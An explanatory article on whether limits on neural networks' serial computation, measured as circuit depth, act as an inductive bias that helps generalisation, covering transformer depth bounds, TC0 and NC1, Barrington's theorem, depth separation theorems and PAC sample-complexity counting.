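# Do limits on serial computation help neural networks generalise?

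## What is a limit on serial computation, and when would it count as an inductive bias?

In serial computation, each step has to wait for the result of an earlier one, whereas parallel steps do not depend on one another and can happen at the same time. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image recognisers, do most of their computation in parallel. A small language model carries out around a billion multiplications to choose its next word, but its longest chain of dependent operations is at most a few thousand steps long. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that the field moved towards parallel designs as its hardware shifted to graphics chips, which run parallel work quickly. This history does not settle whether the shortage of serial steps also affects what networks learn, or whether it makes them more accurate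 on data they have not seen.

### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is made of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The units within a layer can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. The number of units in a layer is its width, and engineers usually use "depth" to mean the number of layers in a network. One run from input to output is a forward pass.

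Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The architecture (how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect) normally stays fixed, so training can change what each step computes but cannot add steps. Any limit the architecture puts on serial computation is therefore set before the network is trained on any data.

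Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each token. These lists pass through a stack of blocks. In a September 2026 article on recent architectures, the machine-learning writer Raschka describes a block as having four parts: attention, which lets each position in the text draw on the others; a small feedforward network; normalisation, which rescales the numbers; and shortcut connections, which carry information past a component. Papers often call a block a layer. After the last block, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

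### Why a learner needs a bias

Generalisation is accuracy on examples that were not in the training data. Fitting the training data does not guarantee it. The section *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent that predicts from four yes-or-no features whether a user will read an article. There are 16 possible combinations of features, and the agent has seen 5. The other 11 could have any answers, so 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, rules agree with everything the agent has observed. For any combination it has not seen, exactly half of those rules predict yes.

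Choosing among the 2,048 requires something besides the data. Mitchell defined a bias in 1980 as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the examples, and Gordon and desJardins start from that definition in their survey of the subject. Such a basis is now usually called an inductive bias.

A learner can have such a bias because it cannot express some rules. If the agent can only consider rules of the form "this feature and not that one", very few of the 2,048 remain. The textbook's term for this is restriction bias. A learner can also have a preference bias. For example, a decision-tree learner can express every yes-or-no rule but favours those with small trees. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks, between hard biases, which make the network unable to express some functions, and soft biases,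 which leave those functions expressible but steer training away from them.

The ability to approximate many functions explains little about why neural networks generalise. People often say networks work because well-known theorems show that they can approximate arbitrary functions, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that equivalent theorems hold for histograms. We still need to explain why training arrives at a function that also works on new data, out of the many that fit the training data.

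A cap on serial steps seems to be a restriction bias, but we can tell which functions it rules out only if we know which ones need many steps, and that is easy to get wrong.

### The steps an algorithm takes and the steps a function needs

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to compute it is to take the parity of the first two bits, then the parity of that result and the third bit, and so on. For 64 bits this takes 63 operations, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before.

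The bits can also be combined in pairs. Thirty-two simultaneous operations reduce the 64 bits to 32 partial answers, 16 more reduce those to 16, and so on until one answer remains. This still takes 63 operations, but they form a tree with 6 levels, so only 6 steps have to happen one after another. No arrangement of two-input operations can use fewer levels, because parity depends on all 64 bits and the output of *k* levels can depend on at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> bits.

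Computing the parity of 64 bits therefore requires only 6 serial steps, although the chain algorithm takes 63. A machine limited to ten serial steps cannot run the chain, but it can still compute the parity. So a task that people solve one step at a time may not need to be solved that way.

Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently from what is already on the grid, whereas each entry in a hard puzzle depends on others that the solver has yet to work out. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as a single hard one, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

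### Measuring depth with circuits

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how many serial steps a network has, but it is a poor measure because the word "layer" doesn't specify exactly what to count. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask whether a normalisation step should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer, which does several things in sequence, should count the same as a single multiplication by a table of weights.

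Their answer comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, or gates, joined by wires that never loop back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, and gates that apply a well-behaved function (ReLU, for instance) to one number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network is then

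Depth(*f*) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes *f* and has a size polynomial in *S*,

where *f* is the function the network computes and *S* is its number of parameters. Because the definition takes a minimum over circuits, it concerns the function and not the way an engineer happened to write the program. Parity gets 6, however one codes it.

Without the condition on size, the definition would be trivial, because a lookup table with an entry for every possible input can compute any function at a depth no greater than the number of input variables. The condition rules out such tables because their size grows exponentially. However, a polynomial bound describes how size grows across a family of networks, so it doesn't limit the size of any single network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a fixed limit of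 10<sup>26</sup> gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small case by hand. The network has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four inputs by four weights, all at once (1 step), adds the four products in a two-level tree (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
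- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hidden layers had 1,024 units instead of four, each sum would need ten levels instead of two, and the total would rise to 25 with the same number of layers. So the number of serial steps grows only logarithmically with width.

### How deep are real models?

The same arithmetic applies to Google's Gemma 3 models, whose designs are public. In Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four models in the table below, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each takes 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the greatest length the model accepts. Reading in the first token and producing the output add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a step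 count from a model's code in seconds.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These are only upper bounds. Any circuit that computes the function proves that the depth is no greater than that circuit's own, but finding the shallowest circuit is in general intractable. Later work gives some idea of how loose the bounds are. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several, and this lowers the figure for the same model, Gemma 3 1B, to 1,954. Figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same counting rules. Even then, they do not strictly rank two models, because one bound may be looser than the other. For example, *How Transparent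 is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the automatic program and reports 21,235 for a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for one with 31 billion. This does not show that the smaller model needs more serial steps.

For standard transformers the layer count turns out to be a fair stand-in. Sheffield and colleagues find a strong correlation between layers and circuit depth across open models, and give an approximate formula:

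depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width of the list of numbers that the model holds for each token, and *n* the length of the text. (The brackets mean rounding up.) Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds about four steps per layer. The formula breaks down for less standard designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, owes some 12,200 steps to a normalisation routine that it repeats many times. Each run of the routine handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their measure. For a question about learning it is certainly misleading, since training has almost nothing to adjust in those steps.

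Models have become deeper slowly. In the same survey of open models, depth grows roughly as the 0.26th power of active parameters, which are the weights a model uses for a given token. A model with 16 times as many active parameters is therefore about twice as deep. The leading closed models may be similar. Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graph of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, has a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

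All these counts depend only on the architecture, not the weights, so they are upper limits on what training could produce. A trained network may use far fewer of its layers to reach an answer. Its effective depth is the number of layers it does use, according to some stated measure.

### Recurrence, loops and written reasoning

Some designs perform more serial steps with the same number of layers. A recurrent neural network processes a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, so its longest chain of serial steps runs along the text as well as up through the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give its depth as on the order of (*L* + *n*) log *d*, compared with *L* (log *n* + log *d*) for a transformer. Doubling the length of the text doubles the part of the recurrent network's chain that runs along it, but adds only a step or two to each of a transformer's attention layers.

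As with parity, a computation that looks serial may not need many serial steps. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, looks serial because engineers usually run it as a recurrent network. But Sheffield and colleagues note that an equivalent parallel calculation exists with only a logarithmic overhead, so the function Mamba computes is not much deeper than a transformer's.

A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same blocks several times. Raschka describes two examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 blocks twice, for 44 block applications, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for 192. Running all the blocks *k* times multiplies the depth by *k* but doesn't change the number of unique parameters (the weights the network stores). Adding ordinary layers increases both.

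Chain of thought adds serial steps without changing the network. The model writes intermediate text and reads it back, and it can't compute each new token until it has the previous one. If Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, the chain from question to answer can be up to a thousand forward passes long, or roughly 4.5 million steps by the hand count.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to know whether people can follow a model's reasoning, so they use a different measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a step a human can read. If written tokens count as readable, the count restarts at each one, and the model's opaque serial depth never exceeds 4,490, however much it writes. The choice of what counts as readable can change the result greatly. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a whole block of text and revises it up to 48 times,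 passing both tokens and raw vectors from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its opaque serial depth of 608,016 if the vectors are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable, although the network performs the same arithmetic in both cases.

For generalisation, what matters is how many serial steps the model can take between the input and the answer, whether or not a human can read them. A transformer learning to predict existing text has one forward pass for each token, so the limit on that pass applies in full. It can take many more serial steps if it writes out its reasoning before answering.

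### Three separate claims

The suggestion that limited depth helps networks generalise contains three claims, and each can be true while the next is false. For example, suppose a network trains only on easy Sudoku puzzles. One rule that fits them fills every blank using only the entries given at the start in its row, column and box. Another rule fills the blanks it can, uses the new entries to fill more, and repeats. Both rules give the same answers on easy puzzles.

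**The exclusion claim** is that a depth limit prevents a network of realistic size from computing some functions. In the example, a network with too few serial steps could not carry out the repeated rule on hard puzzles. The claim is limited to networks of realistic size because, as Liu and colleagues note, a three-layer network of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function. Supporting the claim requires a proof, or at least a well-founded conjecture, that some function needs more steps than the network has. Complexity theory supplies such proofs and conjectures for certain classes of circuit, of which TC0 comes up most often for transformers.

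A shallow circuit of practical size that computes the function would count against the claim that the limit excludes it. For example, the six-level tree shows that parity does not need 63 steps. A shallow network's failure to learn a task is weak evidence for the claim, because suitable weights may exist that training did not find. Even a sound proof may matter little in practice. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem can be serial in general while a parallel method solves most practical cases or approximates the answer closely enough.

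**The preference claim** is that, among functions a network can compute and that fit the data, training favours those needing fewer serial steps. Proofs of exclusion don't bear on this claim because they concern functions the network cannot compute. The test is to give a network enough depth to compute both Sudoku rules, train it on easy puzzles and see which rule it follows on hard ones.

If such networks learned the repeated rule as often as the direct one, that would count against the claim. A fair comparison has to control for description length, because the direct rule is also shorter to describe and a network that learned it might be favouring brevity rather than speed. The measure of simplicity also has to be fixed beforehand. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that any predictor can be seen as favouring simplicity under some measure, so a preference for "simple" functions discovered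 after the fact means very little.

**The benefit claim** is that the exclusion or the preference lowers error on new data. A strong preference for shallow rules could instead raise that error. In the example, the direct rule does no harm on new easy puzzles but fails on hard ones. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measures the bias a task requires as the negative logarithm of the chance that a randomly drawn hypothesis reaches a given error on new data. Suppose 2 of the 2,048 rules in the article-reading example generalise well. The chance of drawing one is 1 in 1,024, so the learner needs 10 bits of guidance. A depth limit that cut the 2,048 rules to 128 and kept both good ones would supply 4 of those bits. If the limit excluded both good rules, no further guidance could lead the learner to a rule that generalises well.

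Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes is more likely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and that a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions does better. In Wilson's curve-fitting experiments, a 15th-order polynomial with larger penalties on its higher-order terms did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, at every amount of data. Those experiments did not vary network depth, but if the result also holds for depth, a deep network with a soft preference for shallow functions would probably generalise better than a shallow network. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that having too few serial steps is a cause of poor generalisation, because a shallow model needs exponentially many weights to solve a serial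 problem, and exponentially more data to train them. They offer this as an explanation for known failures and did not test it by varying depth.

The claim that a limit on serial computation helps generalisation can be tested by comparing two networks that differ in serial depth but in nothing else that matters. If the shallower network makes at least as many errors on new data, the result refutes the claim for the kind of task tested. If it makes fewer errors, the result supports the claim. Comparisons between ordinary networks are seldom this clean, because removing layers also removes weights.

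## Which functions does a depth limit rule out?

The claim that a depth limit rules out certain functions is about what a network could compute with any weights, so mathematicians can test it without training a network. Composing permutations is a good problem to start with because it can be done partly in parallel, even though it looks completely serial.

### Eight permutations in three rounds

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps neighbouring cups eight times: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, and then the same four swaps again. To find where each cup ends up, we can compose the first two swaps into one rearrangement, compose that with the third swap, and so on. This takes seven compositions, done in order because each one after the first uses the previous result.

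Composition is associative, so we can group the swaps in any way as long as we keep their order. For example, we can combine them in pairs. In the table, 31245 means that the cup in position 1 moves to position 3, the cup in position 2 moves to position 1, and so on.

| Round | Swaps combined at the same time | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6; 7 and 8 | 31245; 12534; 31245; 12534 |
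| 2 | 1 to 4; 5 to 8 | 51234; 51234 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 45123 |

Every cup moves two places to the left, and those that move past the left end reappear on the right. We still made seven compositions, but in three rounds. For 1,024 permutations, the same method takes 10 rounds instead of 1,023.

Someone who follows a single cup through the swaps in order has to remember only its current position. Combining the swaps in pairs takes more bookkeeping, because whoever combines swaps 5 and 6 in the first round doesn't yet know where that cup will be and has to work out the result for all five positions.

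The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so a network of fixed depth would need a method that takes the same number of rounds however long the list is. Whether such a method exists is an open problem, and most of what we know about the limits of transformers depends on this problem or ones like it.

### Which classes are known to differ

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that solve them. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each length *n*, and ask how their size and depth grow with *n*. Four classes matter here, and the first three allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in *n*.

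| Class | What it allows | A problem in the class | Is it smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers | Yes, by proof |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Parity | Probably, but without proof |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log *n*; gates with at most two inputs | Composing *n* permutations of five objects | Probably, but without proof |
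| P | Any method that takes polynomial time on an ordinary computer | Evaluating a given circuit, gate by gate | – |

A majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. With a few constant inputs, it can test whether the count of 1s reaches any other threshold.

Parity separates AC0 from TC0. Researchers proved in the early 1980s that no AC0 family computes it, but *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) points out that gates that count can compute it in only two layers. For 64 bits, unit *i* outputs 1 if at least *i* of the bits are 1, and the output alternately adds and subtracts the units. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Parity needed six levels of two-input gates, so the number of steps needed depends on what a single step may do.

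Barrington (2019), in *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem*, recalls that complexity theorists expected the parity result to begin a series of results ending in a proof that P differs from NP. Progress stopped at circuits with majority gates. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even smaller than P, although most complexity theorists believe both.

Lower bounds on circuits are hard to prove even without a depth limit. The established bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grow only in proportion to the length of the input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that an OpenAI preprint from November 2026 may contain the first bound that grows faster, for checking a list for duplicates. Separating TC0 from P would require finding a problem in P for which the size of constant-depth circuits outgrows every polynomial.

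### Why five objects are the hard case

Composing permutations of two objects is the same as computing parity, because each bit either swaps the objects or leaves them alone. Composing permutations of three or four objects is also in TC0. With five objects, the problem becomes as hard as any in NC1. Barrington (1986) discovered the reason while studying a different question in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*.

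Barrington's thesis describes a chimpanzee that knows only a few symbols, sees one black or white square at a time, and follows a long list of instructions. Other researchers had conjectured that no list of polynomial length would let the chimpanzee decide whether most squares are black. Barrington proved that, with five symbols, lists of polynomial length are enough for this problem and every other problem in NC1.

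Each instruction looks at one input bit and contributes one of two permutations of five objects. The answer is the composition of all of them. Let "true" be a permutation that moves all five objects round in a single cycle, and let "false" be the one that moves nothing. To compute *A* AND *B*, carry out *A*, carry out *B*, undo *A*, and then undo *B*. If *A* is false, only *B* and its reversal remain, and they cancel. The same happens if *B* is false. If both are true, they need not cancel. Take

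*A*: 1→2→3→4→5→1 and *B*: 1→3→5→4→2→1.

The four moves together give 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is again a single cycle of all five objects, so it can represent "true" for the next gate. NOT gates add no instructions, and OR can be built from AND and NOT.

Each AND gate uses the instructions for *A* and for *B* twice, so a circuit of depth *D* becomes a list of at most 4<sup>*D*</sup> permutations. If the depth is *c* log₂ *n*, the list has at most *n*<sup>2*c*</sup> permutations, which is polynomial in *n*. So a TC0 family that composed permutations of five objects could evaluate every NC1 circuit, and TC0 would equal NC1.

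The trick fails with four objects or fewer. Each nested level of carrying out and undoing permutations in this way has a smaller set of possible results, and after at most three levels every object ends up where it started. Group theorists call such sets of permutations solvable. The smallest unsolvable one is A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that take an even number of swaps), so experimenters use it as a test.

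### A transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) make the link to language models in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume that each number inside a transformer has on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens in the text. That is enough bits for one position to refer to any other, but too few for a single number to hold the whole text. They then replace the transformer, piece by piece, with a threshold circuit.

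- A function of *c* log *n* bits has only *n*<sup>*c*</sup> possible inputs. A circuit of depth 3 can list them all, with one AND gate for each, and still have polynomial size. Such small tables can replace the embedding of each token, the score that attention gives to a pair of positions, the weighting of each position, and the rest of the layer.
- Attention also adds up numbers from all *n* positions, which is too much input for a table. Threshold gates can do this sum to the required precision in a constant depth, *s*.

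A layer needs tables at three stages and two such sums, one after another, so its depth is 9 + 2*s*. The initial embedding adds 3. A transformer with *L* layers therefore has a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L*,

in which *n* does not appear. The circuit gets wider as the text gets longer, but never deeper, so the transformer is in TC0. This holds for any weights, and training therefore cannot take a single forward pass outside the class. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extended the result to numbers far more precise than any real system uses.

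If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations of five objects in one pass. If TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer can always decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent.

One function, the permanent, can be ruled out without relying on a conjecture. It is a sum of products over a square table of numbers, like the determinant but with every sign positive. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Allender that the permanent is outside the version of TC0 in which a very simple program can describe every circuit in the family. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a 2026 survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues, places transformers in that version. But the permanent is a poor example of a serial problem. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's Claude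 has written a computer-checked proof that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. This limit applies at any depth, so the obstacle seems to be the total amount of computation.

Adding two binary numbers is in AC0, as Barrington notes, so membership in TC0 gives no reason why a transformer should fail at it. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless include multi-digit addition among the tasks that transformers of fixed depth cannot compute. If a transformer adds badly, we have to look for another cause, such as its training.

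### What logarithmic depth adds

A transformer can escape these limits if it gains a few layers each time the text doubles in length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove this for regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. Each symbol changes the machine's state in a fixed way, so a string amounts to a list of changes to compose, and the tree from the cup example applies. For strings of length *n* it takes

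4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers.

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of length 64, and 80 for strings of length 262,144. In a looped version, the transformer repeats one block of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times and then applies nine more layers, so the same weights work at every length.

They also construct a transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a network of *n* points. Each round checks, for every pair of points, whether some third point joins two paths already found. This doubles the path length that the search covers, so the transformer uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers in total. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points. It also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. They call the 80-layer limit of 2.1 billion points practically unbounded, but that many points would take about 10<sup>28</sup> blank tokens.

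Extra width is a poor substitute. A transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in *n*. To see whether this matters in training, the 2025 paper tested transformers on lists of up to 1,024 permutations from A5. Some networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, while others had 6 layers and a width of between 128 and 1,024. The researchers recorded the longest list, *n*, that the best network of each shape handled with at least 95% accuracy, and fitted two lines:

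layers = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8, and *n* = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7.

According to both lines, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 handles about 23 permutations. Doubling its width raises this to about 30, while quadrupling its number of layers raises it to about 310. Both changes multiply the number of weights by roughly four, so the difference is hard to attribute to the number of weights.

The experiment shows only what training found, so a 6-layer network with better weights might do more. The construction is not an upper limit either. It guarantees only 16 permutations for 24 layers, and the trained networks handled about twenty times as many, although with some errors. The theory predicted the logarithmic shape of the curve much better than it predicted the lengths.

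### Chain of thought and other ways to add steps

A model that writes out enough intermediate results can compute functions outside TC0 without extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of written steps proportional to log *n* is not enough. Yuan and colleagues report that a number proportional to *n* is enough for every regular language, and that *T* steps let a constant-depth transformer simulate any circuit with *T* gates. A polynomial number of steps is therefore enough for every problem in P.

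A transformer could therefore handle a list of 1,024 permutations in one pass with 45 layers, or use far fewer layers and write down the arrangement after each permutation. Writing out steps is a less efficient way to add serial computation here, because the model applies the permutations one at a time instead of using the tree.

Running a network many times does not always let it solve harder problems. A diffusion model starts from noise and improves its output over many passes, often hundreds. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC0, the diffusion model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many passes. This is because a well-trained model's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of passes, so if infinitely many passes solve a problem, a fixed number already comes close. The theorem applies only to models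 that have been trained to remove noise, do so accurately, and have an output whose size stays fixed as the problem grows.

### Separations that need no conjecture

For networks that work with real numbers, some exclusions are proved outright. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, shows that for every whole number *k* there is a function with these properties:

- A ReLU network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 units computes it exactly.
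- Every ReLU network with at most *k* layers and at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> units has an average error of at least 1/64.

The proof counts oscillations. A few ReLU units can compute a tent, a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its range and falls back to 0 over the second. Feeding the tent's output into another tent gives a sawtooth with two teeth, made of four straight pieces. Each further tent doubles the number of pieces, so *k* tents give 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Placing units side by side only adds pieces. Telgarsky shows that a ReLU network with *m* units in *l* layers can cross the halfway height at most about 2(2*m*/*l*)<sup>*l*</sup> times. The number of layers appears in the exponent, while the number of units appears only in the base. A function that crosses far less often than the sawtooth must miss many of its teeth.

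With *k* = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a 20-layer network would need more than a million units. With *k* = 10, the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving, because the deep network has 3,012 units and the shallow one is only guaranteed to need more than 1,024. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the deep network's size grows with the square of the shallow network's depth instead of the cube.

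For *k* = 20, the sawtooth has on the order of 2<sup>8000</sup> teeth between 0 and 1. A 32-bit number can take only about 4 billion values, so a computer that stores its inputs in 32 bits could not tell the teeth apart. The function takes many steps to compute but is very easy to describe, because when the input is a single number, the deep network has only five distinct parameters and reuses them in every layer.

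Eldan and Shamir found a less extreme function, whose value at a point in *d* dimensions depends (approximately) only on the point's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can compute it with a width proportional to *d*<sup>19/4</sup>. A two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially in *d* to bring the mean squared error below a fixed constant. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same result as a gap between two-layer and one-layer networks, because it doesn't count the output as a layer.

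A three-layer network can compute the function in two simple steps, first adding up the squares of the coordinates and then applying another function to the total. In a two-layer network, each unit varies in only one direction. A function of distance from the origin varies in every direction, and in many dimensions it takes exponentially many units to cover them. The function's slope here grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, *d*, so the proof doesn't rely on exponentially fine detail. The slope can still be very large, since for 100 inputs *d*<sup>19/4</sup> is about 3 billion, before including the unspecified constant.

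### Problems that may need a long chain of steps

Logarithmic depth is enough for permutations and paths, but other problems may need far more. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it at a depth that grows no faster than some power of log *n*, and inherently serial otherwise. Composing permutations is parallel by this definition, even though a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do it for lists of every length.

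The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that reasoning, decision making and modelling changing systems need more serial computation, and that more parallel computation alone will not be enough. Most of the examples given for it rest on P-complete problems. If any one of these had shallow circuits, every problem in P would too. The standard P-complete problem is to evaluate a given circuit, where each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed it.

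- **Cellular automata.** Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, each according to its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Eight simple rules define it, yet it can carry out any computation, and predicting a cell after *N* updates is P-complete.
- **Moving bodies.** Billiard balls that bounce off one another and off walls can act as logic gates, so an exact prediction of their positions is at least as hard as evaluating a circuit.
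- **Decisions over time.** Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which even a nearly optimal choice of action requires serial computation.
- **Mathematical questions.** A school word problem is a set of quantities that depend on one another, and working through them resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit.

All of this depends on the belief that some problems in P are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues' caveats about worst cases and approximate answers weaken some examples more than others. The billiard-ball computer needs balls in carefully chosen positions, so it is weak evidence that predicting ordinary collisions is serial. Word problems are serial only in that they can be made ever longer. A typical school problem has a handful of dependent steps, far fewer than the thousands in a forward pass of even a small language model.

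On several sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning gave better results than a majority vote over many short chains with the same total number of tokens. This is evidence that serial steps are useful for such problems, but it doesn't show that a shallower computation could not have found the answers.

### A real network has one size

"Not in TC0" means that no single depth works for inputs of every length at polynomial size. A real network has a fixed depth, a fixed width and a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their results apply only when *n* is large enough, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when *n* is small. None of the theorems about TC0 gives the length at which a particular model must fail.

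The restriction on size matters just as much, because nothing else rules out lookup tables. A table for a function of *n* bits has a depth of only 3 and needs at most about 2<sup>*n*</sup> AND gates. For 20 bits, that is about a million gates, far fewer than the number of weights in a small language model. For 64 bits, it is about 18 billion billion. A depth limit therefore excludes no functions of short enough inputs, although a network that learned such a table would have no rule for inputs it had not seen.

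Between these extremes, extra size can make up for some missing depth. There are 120 permutations of five objects. A table that combines two of them has 120², or 14,400, entries, and with such tables our eight permutations take three rounds. A table that combines three is still practical, with about 1.7 million entries, and cuts the work to two rounds. Finishing in one round would take a table for all eight, which is impractical because it would have about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> entries. Whether a depth limit rules out a function therefore depends on the network's size, and only a calculation for that particular function can show which depths are too shallow for a given size.

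Merrill and Sabharwal mention that these limits might help learning by narrowing the set of functions a network can represent, but they say they have no evidence for this. Judging by the excluded functions, whether the limits help probably depends on the task. If the data vary smoothly, a network loses nothing by being unable to fit a sawtooth with 2<sup>8000</sup> teeth. But if the task is to compose long lists of permutations and the network is too shallow for them, more data will not make up for the missing steps.

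## Does a smaller depth reduce the amount of data needed to learn?

A depth limit could reduce the number of examples a network needs to learn a good rule, or the computing time a training algorithm needs to find one. These are different quantities, because a set of examples can rule out all but one reasonable rule even when every known method of finding that rule would take impractically long.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the framework that researchers use to study how much data and computation learning requires. Leslie Valiant introduced the framework in 1984. The learner sees inputs drawn at random from some fixed distribution and labelled by an unknown rule. It knows only that the rule belongs to a certain class, such as all circuits up to a given size. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a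 rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. The number of examples it needs, called its sample complexity, is counted separately from its running time.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose there are *N* candidate rules, one of them correct, and the learner picks any candidate that fits all *m* examples. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. The chance that at least one bad candidate survives is then at most *N* times that. It stays below δ if

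*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, derives a similar bound for rules that make some errors on the training data.

Take circuits with 100 yes-or-no inputs and 1,000 gates, each of which combines two values. There are 16 possible gates, so naming one takes 4 bits. Each of its two wires comes from one of the 100 inputs or 1,000 gates, which takes about 10.1 bits per wire. That makes about 24.2 bits per gate and 24,200 bits for the whole circuit, so there are at most 2<sup>24,200</sup> candidates. For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives

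(24,200 × 0.693 + 3) / 0.1 ≈ 168,000 examples.

This calculation doesn't use depth, so 168,000 examples would be enough whether the 1,000 gates form a long chain or a shallow tree.

A depth limit rules out some circuits, but the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate circuits. Ruling out half of the candidates reduces the number of examples by about 7. To halve the 168,000 examples, the limit would have to rule out all but about one circuit in 2<sup>12,100</sup>.

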